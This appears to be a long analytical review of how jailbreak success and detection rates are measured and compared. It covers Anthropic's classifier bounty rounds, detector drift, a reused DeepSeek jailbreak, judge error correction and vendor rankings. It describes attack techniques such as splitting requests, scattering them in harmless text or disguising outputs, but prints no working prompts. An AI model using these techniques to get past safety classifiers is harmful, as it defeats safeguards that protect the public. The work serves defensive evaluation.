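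Leading commercial models show a similar split. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made 50,000 attempts with attacks that encode a request, split it up or wrap it in a template, and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of them. Adaptive attacks, which worked by changing how a request was framed, succeeded far more often. When the study compared models on matched attacks, it found two changes that a single average would have hidden. Robustness appeared to improve against a program that searches for attacks, largely because Fable 5 declined to engage. Robustness to persuasion fell, even when the study counted only the prompts that the models had answered.

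### Anthropic's classifiers, round by round

Anthropic has published results from several generations of one safeguard, the Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reported the first round in January 2025, a bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report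 and paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a software fault kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports contained such partial jailbreaks, which got answers to more than six questions. But in many of the best reports, testers had exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by drawing out very long answers that collected points through sheer volume. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report had answers to more than five questions.

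The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic built a revised system that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic also used the revised methods to train a version covering the prototype's full range of weapons, and reran a sample of the bounty prompts on it. The success rate was lower than the prototype's 0.5%. But the bounty hunters had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not be fully representative.

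In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system built with the revised technique. Anthropic reported 339 participants, the same number that passed the first of the eight questions, so the count may leave out people who tried and never passed one. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The classifiers stayed the same all week, although in normal use Anthropic could have updated them after seeing the attacks. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether each answer was good enough, which made their job easier.

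Further testing revealed two classes of attack that the old design handled badly. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text, so the classifier that read the input missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so the classifier that read only the output missed it. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads the answer together with the request. Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needed by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations.

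The table lists these rounds and one later attack. In the four rounds of the 2026 paper, a "serious" finding is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's score. A universal finding is one that got it to answer all eight.

| Round | System | Testers | Effort | Success rule | Findings | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
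| Bounty, reported January 2025 | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | Over 3,000 hours | Ten of ten questions | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Automated test, January 2025 | Revised system, chemical weapons only | Program | 10,000 attacks | A quarter of the expected topics, including two harmful ones | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | System built with the revised technique | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Eight of eight questions | Four people passed, one with a universal jailbreak | Probably as in the row above |
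| 2026 paper, old design | Separate input and output classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Bounty hunters | 695,000 queries | Serious or universal | 13 serious, of which 4 universal | 0.073% |
| 2026 paper, exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Bounty hunters | 226,000 queries | Same | 2 serious, of which 1 universal | 0.038% |
| 2026 paper, two stages | Claude Opus 4 | Bounty hunters | 569,000 queries | Same, with four new questions | 5 serious, none universal | 0.036% |
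| 2026 paper, final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty hunters | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | As for two stages | 1 serious, not universal | 0.050% |
| Automated attack, reported May 2026 | Deployed classifier, three Claude models | Program | 25 questions | Classifier doesn't block the exchange | 92–100% not blocked | Not measured |

### Which of these rounds can be compared?

The automated test from January 2025 gives the clearest comparison because Anthropic ran the same attacks on the same model with and without classifiers. The fall in the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% therefore measures how much protection the classifiers added against those attacks.

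The results of the bounty and the public challenge are hard to compare, even though testers spent similar numbers of hours on them. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty and one in the public challenge, but Anthropic had changed the questions, participants, feedback and system in between. The bounty's system refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and correcting that probably made the attackers' job easier.

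In the 2026 paper, the old design and the exchange classifier were tested under the same rules, and Anthropic had set both to refuse 0.1% of a public sample of conversations. They protected different models, but Anthropic argues that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. The exchange classifier had about half as many serious findings per query, but chance could easily explain the difference. The old design received 75% of the queries, so if the two were equally vulnerable, it would have about 11 of the 15 serious findings on average. It actually had 13, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about 25% of the time.

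The two-stage system and the final version can also be compared fairly, because Anthropic used its revised rules for both. Their rates, 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000, are too close to tell apart.

The old design and the final version are harder to compare. By the time Anthropic tested the two-stage system, it had replaced four of the eight questions and given testers practice questions with marking schemes. It had also raised the top reward to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. Serious findings could therefore have fallen partly because testers had less reason to submit partial successes. Even without that problem, a split of 13 findings to 1 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than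 5% of the time, so the newer designs are probably stronger, though the change in rules may account for some of the gap.

Comparisons of false alarms need the same care. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its final version and 0.073% for its own copy of the old design. The apparent sevenfold improvement comes from the paper's comparison of the final version with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final version. The final version's clearer advantage is in computation, since it adds only 3.5% as much as the old design did.

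The clean results also depended on who did the testing, since expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs no access to a system's internals. The study tested it on 25 harmful biology questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the deployed classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the exchanges. This miss rate is for one sophisticated attack, so it can't be compared with the bounty's one finding in 198,000 queries.

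The models also lost less than 5% of their capability under the attack. Some earlier attacks reduced capability much more. On a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack that scattered requests and disguised answers, and to 32.3% under another. Anthropic had warned that attackers could probably develop versions that reduced capability less.

### When attackers follow the fashion

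Many attackers copy a popular jailbreak without studying the safeguard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector becomes less effective as the popular jailbreaks change. The researchers collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. The researchers simulated ten uses a day, assuming that novices choose jailbreaks with many votes and experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest.

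One jailbreak detector was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though nobody had designed an attack against it.

A second detector was retrained every week on its own labels for that week's queries. With both detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the one that was never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on perfect human labels did no better.

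A detector could improve by training on its own labels because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector still recognised nearly all of this week's jailbreaks and could learn their new features before they changed again. The benefit almost disappeared when the detector started with only a week of human labels and was retrained monthly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it then caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

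The retrained detector also did poorly against sudden changes in attacks. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that had drawn harmful answers. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. It looks for prompts that produce harmful answers, swaps other harmful requests into them, and checks whether the model answers those as well. The monitor was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, so a developer might use it to find new attacks and then train the detector on them.

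The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, and its attacks date from 2023. Its 0.3% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for people who copied that year's popular jailbreaks, but it is of little use as an estimate for experts like those in CAISI's exercise, who raised the success rate by 70 percentage points on an unchanged model.

### An old attack on a new DeepSeek model

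A jailbreak for an older model can still work on a newer one if the developer doesn't retrain the model to resist it. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. According to *Security Stress Test*, the jailbreak worked unchanged on every harmful request and took an attacker about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack.

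DeepSeek-V4-Pro had refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly. A test without jailbreaks would have given it a perfect score.

A fixed attack set is most useful for checking whether old attacks still work. If one does, the safeguard has a known vulnerability, and no further testing is needed to establish that. DeepSeek cannot control downloaded copies of its model, but FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have screened for a jailbreak that was already public.

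### Fitting the safeguard to the test

A developer who keeps patching the attacks in a test will eventually do well on that test. Nasr and colleagues argue that fitting known examples too closely is especially dangerous in security. In most machine learning, a model that does this may still be useful on similar cases, but a real attacker will look for a case that isn't similar. They found that defences that kept attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

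Anthropic also warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting. In its automated test from 2025, it set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training. For a later test, it used only attacks from people whose work had never entered the training data. But when it combined pairs of classifiers in that later test, it chose their weights by minimising the attacks' success rate on the test set. This makes the reported rates too favourable, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

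Held-out attacks can reveal whether a classifier has memorised its training examples. But people wrote them before the new safeguard existed, so the developer also needs adaptive attacks to learn whether someone can get around the classifier.

Patching known attacks can be worthwhile even if it hardly slows an expert. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. In the example with 200 working attacks, suppose the 40 in the fixed set were the only public ones. Blocking them would add an hour and a quarter to the expert's search, but someone who can only copy public attacks would have none that work. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, which found a 40-fold difference in attack time, the shorter time came from a public attack that worked on one system within ten minutes.

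The protection lasts until someone publishes a new attack, so it depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose a new attack appears every 30 days. If the developer blocks each one after three days, someone who copies published attacks has a working one 10% of the time. If blocking takes 15 days, they have one 50% of the time. Testing with a fixed set of attacks at the end of the month would show a success rate of 0% in both cases.

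## When can two success or detection rates be compared?

Success rates can differ between equally strong safeguards because the testers counted attempts differently, chose different requests or used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues work out the conditions under which a comparison avoids these problems. Their experiments use versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, so we can learn little from them about the safety of current models. But the same measurement mistakes could occur with any model.

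### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, so a claim that one system or attack is better than another is a claim about two such probabilities.

They define the probability with a threat model that has three parts, M = (s, D, C):

- s is the true success criterion. Given a request P and the system's response R, s(R; P) is 1 if the response is the kind of harmful help the testers care about, and 0 if it isn't.
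- D is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often.
- C is the set of conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information, and whether they can practise on the target system.

A counting rule then turns the results of individual attempts into one result per request. With one attempt per request, the probability of success is

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn from D under the conditions C.

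Testers can't observe s or D directly, so they use a judge J in place of s and a list of requests in place of D. They then report the share of requests that J scores as 1.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities are worth comparing, which they usually aren't if one is for a single attempt and the other is for hundreds. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates its probability.

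Following the same procedure in both tests doesn't guarantee that their rates can be compared. If a developer has trained its new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing on the new model as on the old one. The procedures don't have to be identical either. An adaptive test uses different attacks on every system, but its results may still be comparable if the attackers had the same skill, budget and information.

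### One attempt against 392

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They ran the GCG search for 500 steps, added the final string and sampled one response. Their own attack left the request unchanged but varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, which gave their attack 392 chances per request. A scoring program then picked the most promising response for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this method gives only a slightly lower success rate than letting the judge see all the responses.

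If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can get a nearly perfect score if it has 392 chances and needs to succeed only once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, by testing 392 of the strings it produced during its 500 steps.

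Two rates can sometimes be compared even when the number of attempts differs, because extra attempts can only raise the rate. If attackers succeed on 10% of requests to one system with 100 attempts at each request, and on 30% of the same requests to another system with one attempt at each, the first system is stronger against that attack. In the comparison with GCG, however, the attack with the higher rate also had more attempts, so we can't tell which attack was better.

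We cannot convert a one-attempt success rate into a many-attempt rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose one system always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of answering each request on every attempt. Both have a one-attempt success rate of 20%. After 49 attempts per request, the first system's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%.

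Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They sampled 49 responses to each request at every setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance of success to others that almost never succeeded at less random settings.

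Repeated attempts can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request but only one for the baseline, which sent each request unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts per request on Llama 2 7B Chat, with the model set to produce very random outputs, and it succeeded on 83% of requests. In the earlier test, the best of the 17 attacks reached 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

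The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the small gap means little. Some of the 83% may also be false successes, because very random settings can produce nonsense. Huang and colleagues built the judge used for the 83%, and they had noticed it accepting responses made up only of control symbols. Even so, anyone who introduces an attack that needs 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than making the plain request 50 times.

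The name of a rate doesn't always reveal how the researchers counted. Suppose testers try three attacks once on each of four requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Attack B | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| Attack C | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |

Five of the 12 attempts (42%) succeed. The best single attack works on two of the four requests (50%). Each request has at least one attack that works on it, which gives a rate of 100%. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both the 50% and the 100%. Both figures tend to rise as testers add attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

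### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues based their 160 requests on the usage policies of large AI providers. Even when the requests were sent unchanged and only once, models answered 31% to 52% of them, and 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates are weak evidence that the models were very unsafe, because some of the requests were mild. For example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

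Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time. One clearly called for an answer that violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that attacks could defeat OpenAI's ban.

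Harmless requests in a test set can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. A system that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 has an attack success rate of 30%, while a system that refuses everything has a rate of 0%. The first system looks worse, although it is equally safe and much more useful.

Rates for different topics are also hard to compare, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If a model answers a larger share of requests about crime than about hate speech, the crime requests may have been milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets were sampled from real users' requests, since it would show which kind of harmful request the system answers more often in live use.

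### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of true successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. True successes make up a share α of the responses and contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR × (1 − α). On average, the measured rate is therefore

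TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, half the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For 100 responses per system, the numbers work out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| True successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
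| Failures that the judge wrongly counts | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successes on system A and counts more failures as successes on system B. A reader who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems would have no reason to suspect the 14-point gap.

If TPR and FPR are the same on both systems, the difference between the measured rates is

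(TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₂),

where α₁ and α₂ are the true rates. The judge's errors shrink the true difference but can't reverse it, as long as TPR is greater than FPR. If the judge in Anthropic's automated test was equally accurate with and without classifiers, the true fall in the success rate was at least as large as the measured one, from 86% to 4.4%.

A judge's accuracy often depends on the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges repeatedly misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. With a rule-based judge, the same attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

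Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives much more damaging. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined an attack that samples many responses and succeeds if the judge accepts any of them. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the apparent jailbreaks were false, and the judge wrongly accepted about 1.4% of the responses. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 51% after 50 attempts and over 99% after 392, so after 392 attempts a model that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on nearly every request. When a second judge also had to accept the response, the number of requests on which one small model was never jailbroken rose from 2 to 23.

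### Correcting the rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It gives 50% for both system A, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and system B, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, so the apparent gap disappears.

An imperfect judge makes the measured rate too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). False positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). The judge on the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues has a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%, which puts that point at about 9%. Its errors therefore make weak safeguards look stronger than they are and very strong ones look slightly more vulnerable than they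 are.

The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its true positive rate (TPR) is greater than its false positive rate (FPR). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition. The correction becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other, because it divides by their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

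*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked two judges, an older version of GPT-4 and a program that looks for keywords, against human labels for 100 responses. Both missed 13.2% of the successes, but GPT-4 wrongly counted 4.8% of the failures as successes, while the keyword program wrongly counted 53.2%. These percentages imply that 38 of the responses were true successes and 62 were failures.

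| | GPT-4 | Keyword program |
|---|---|---|
| TPR − FPR | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Measured rate when the true rate is 10% | 13% | 57% |
| Measured rate when the true rate is 20% | 21% | 60% |
| Margin of error after correcting the second figure | ±6 points | ±30 points |

The margins are at 95% confidence and use the variance formula from Lee and colleagues. They assume an unlimited number of test responses, so all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 human labels. With the keyword program, a true rate of 20% cannot be distinguished from zero. Doubling the true rate from 10% to 20% changes the program's measured rate by only 3 points.

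Labelling more responses reduces the margin of error. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the measured rate is 30%. About 200 labelled responses are then enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Testers can somewhat reduce the number of labels they need by labelling a small sample first, then labelling more of whichever kind of response adds more uncertainty.

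But testers need to check the judge separately on each system. If a developer corrects system B's result using error rates measured on system A, the estimate for B becomes (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 73%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data, where judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence.

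The formula also fails for a judge that never marks a response as a success, because its TPR and FPR are both zero and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer-service transactions, concludes that a rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the responses. This problem adds to the sampling uncertainty that remains after any test with no successes.

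### How reliable are model judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the harshest recent assessment of automated judges. People labelled 6,642 responses that four open-weight models gave to direct requests and several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. Moving a judge's threshold didn't help, because its scores barely separated the two groups. For one judge, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging the scores didn't help much either, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

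These results exaggerate how often judges are wrong in an ordinary test. People in the study labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals and other easy cases. If 80% of the responses in a test are obvious refusals that a judge always labels correctly, and it labels 55% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 91%. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on a normal sample even if its verdicts on disputed responses are nearly random.

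Disputed responses matter most when an attack makes many attempts. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. This correction can only lower a rate, because the study had no human labels for responses that the first judge rejected and couldn't count successes that the judge missed.

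Missed successes can be just as serious. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 responses to eight model judges with the same marking scheme. The judges counted between 1.0% and 24.8% of them as full compliance. In a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B found no full compliance, while a stronger reference judge found 128 cases. The two judges still agreed on 78% of that set because most of the responses were refusals. A developer who checked only how often the judges agreed might have certified a vulnerable model as safe.

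Llama 3.1 8B and two other small judges usually labelled the missed successes as evasive. Many attacks present the request as fiction or a historical account, and the marking scheme listed fictional and educational framing as signs of evasion. The small judges apparently labelled responses by this framing and missed the harmful content inside it. Without these three judges, the highest compliance rate from any judge was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest on each of four sets of responses, so a change of judge could turn a 10% success rate into one between 17% and 28%.

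Decisions about the marking scheme also affected the results. Some responses to a request about stealing card data explained how to protect it instead. Counting these as evasions rather than refusals, together with two smaller rulings, raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 16.3 percentage points but hardly changed its compliance rate. Bin Safi recommends reporting exactly which judge was used, how many times it read each response and how often it used each label. The label counts make it easy to spot a judge that never labels anything as a success.

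Judges designed for safety also disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks that continue over several messages, success rates for the same two target models differed by about 30% depending on which of two recent models built to classify harmful content was the judge. Agreement between judges and people also varied with the target model.

Some evidence supports the use of automated judges. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges with five kinds of instructions and found that GPT-4o and several larger open-weight models agreed closely with human labels. Nearly all the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer failed to meet the study's selection criteria, which fits Bin Safi's results. But the eight datasets contained only 534 examples, 34 of them involving jailbreaks, and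 only one person labelled each dataset. The best judges can probably handle clear cases, but testers still need human labels for disputed ones.

Two rates checked against human labels may still not be comparable, because the labellers may have defined success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail. A biologist checking for correct and useful help would reject some of those responses. Timm and colleagues report their judge's error rates separately for each model and domain, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, but such error rates still depend on what the human labellers counted as success.

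### Detection depends on the false-alarm rate

A classifier typically gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. A developer can therefore raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, without improving the classifier.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of attacks follow the same curve, but with an average of 2. To flag 1% of harmless requests, the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. The average attack scores slightly less than that, so the classifier catches only 37% of attacks. If the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless requests, the threshold falls to 1.64 and the classifier catches 64%. In general,

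detection rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − d),

where d is the distance between the two averages, here 2, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |

All four rows describe the same classifier, so a developer who reported 37% one year and 64% the next might have changed only the threshold.

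Readers can correct for the threshold if they assume that scores follow the bell curves, since each row of the table gives d = 2. Real scores rarely fit such curves, especially at the extremes, where developers usually set their thresholds. It is safer to compare both classifiers at the same false-alarm rate, as Piet and colleagues did when they set their two jailbreak detectors to flag 0.1% of harmless queries. Better still, developers can publish detection rates for a range of thresholds.

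Detection rates measured at the same false-alarm rate still aren't comparable if the harmless requests differ. Suppose biology students' questions score 1 on average, because they resemble attacks more than ordinary conversations do. With the threshold at 2.33, the classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests but 9% of the students' questions. A second developer with the same classifier might instead set the threshold at 3.33, so that it flags 1% of the students' questions. The detection rate would then fall from 37% to 9%, although both developers could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 1%.

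The detection rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose obvious attacks score 3 on average and disguised ones score 1. At the original threshold of 2.33, the classifier catches 75% of the obvious attacks and 9% of the disguised ones. The overall detection rate is then 62% if 80% of the attacks in a test are obvious, but 22% if only 20% are. Two detection rates are therefore comparable only if they are measured against the same mix of attacks and at the same false-alarm rate on the same kind of harmless traffic. When attackers have changed their methods between two rounds, developers can still compare detection rates within each class of attack.

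### When an example is enough

Many red teams want to find an example of a failure rather than measure a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism. One working universal jailbreak proves that an attacker can defeat the safeguard, however many attempts failed before it. Someone still has to check that the answers are harmful, because a judge's false positive doesn't show that the safeguard failed.

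Their criticism is also weaker against measurements of effort. When testers report how many hours or attempts they needed, the number of attempts is part of the result, so it can't inflate the result unnoticed.

A developer who reruns a fixed attack set and makes claims only about those attacks avoids most of these problems too. If the requests, counting rule and judge stay the same, the main remaining risk is that the judge applies its criteria differently to the new model's responses.

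D, the distribution of harmful requests, is the hardest part of the formal threat model to apply. Developers see some of the requests attackers send to their systems, but not the ones attackers would send if the safeguards were weaker. Attackers also choose requests based on what works. A precise definition of D may therefore be partly guesswork. Testers can avoid some of the guesswork by agreeing on a list of requests and limiting their claim to it, though the result then applies to fewer real attacks.

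### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Is the claim about the attacks in the test, or about attackers in general?
2. Did both tests use the same requests, and would a full answer to each one really be harmful?
3. Did the attackers have similar skill, information and budgets?
4. How many attempts did each request get, and was one success enough?
5. What did the judge count as success: any compliance, or correct and useful help?
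6. Did people check the judge on each system and each kind of attack, and what were its TPR and FPR?
7. For a detector, what was the false-alarm rate, on which harmless traffic, and against which attacks?
8. If something differed between the tests, which result did it favour? When a system looks stronger despite facing more attempts or better attackers, the mismatch makes the claim more convincing.

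## Do different kinds of test rank systems alike?

A test regime is a kind of test with its own rules. Within one regime, most of that checklist is met automatically, because every model gets the same requests, counting rule and judge. Two regimes may share none of these, in which case their success rates can't be compared. They might still rank the models in the same order, and a buyer choosing between models may need only the ranking.

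By December 2026 at least six organisations had each compared several models. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, published a study of 15 closed models in May. Tech Against Terrorism, a London research group, surveyed 134 models in October. On 1 December Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched its Safety Index. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, and FAR.AI ranks four models by the cost of breaking their safeguards.

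| Regime | Attacks | Headline result | Would a model that refused everything come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single-turn | One message | Share of attacks that succeed | Yes |
| Cisco, multi-turn | Conversations that continue after a refusal | Share of attacks that succeed | Yes |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, chemical and biological misuse | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Yes |
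| Safety Index | Harmful requests, some with common adversarial techniques | Weighted mix of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | No |
| AILuminate | Harmful requests with and without jailbreaks | Loss of safety under attack | Yes |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 627 requests a terrorist might make | Complete answer, useful advice or provisional pass | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Combinations of known techniques | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Yes |

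### Cisco's two rankings of the same models

Cisco sent the 15 models it tested about 30,000 one-off messages. It also made nearly 7,000 attacks in more than 1,400 conversations, in which the attacker could take on a persona, split up the request, reword it after a refusal or escalate gradually. The two tests ranked the models differently, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. For more than half the models, the two success rates were at least 15 percentage points apart.

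| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Higher than its multi-turn rate | About 8% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Not given | 88% |

Help Net Security gives both single-message and conversation rates for too few models to calculate a rank correlation, but the order at the top clearly reverses. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better than Nova 2 Lite on single messages but worse in conversations.

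All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates in conversations than in single-message tests. This is odd, because an attacker who can continue after the first message can't do worse than one who has to stop, provided both start with the same message. Unless this was chance, Cisco's two tests must have differed in something besides length, such as the requests or the techniques. Nova 2 Lite's first place is therefore weak evidence that it resists persistent attackers best.

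The 3-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and the best Claude model is also within the margin of error. If Cisco divided the conversations equally, each model had about 93, which gives a margin of about 8 points. Even if we treat all 7,000 attacks as independent, the margin is about 4 points.

Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst multi-turn result with reasoning turned off, which is the default. When Cisco turned reasoning on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering, the attack success rate fell by more than 40 points, to roughly half. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference. Two testers using different settings could therefore rank the same model very differently without either making a mistake.

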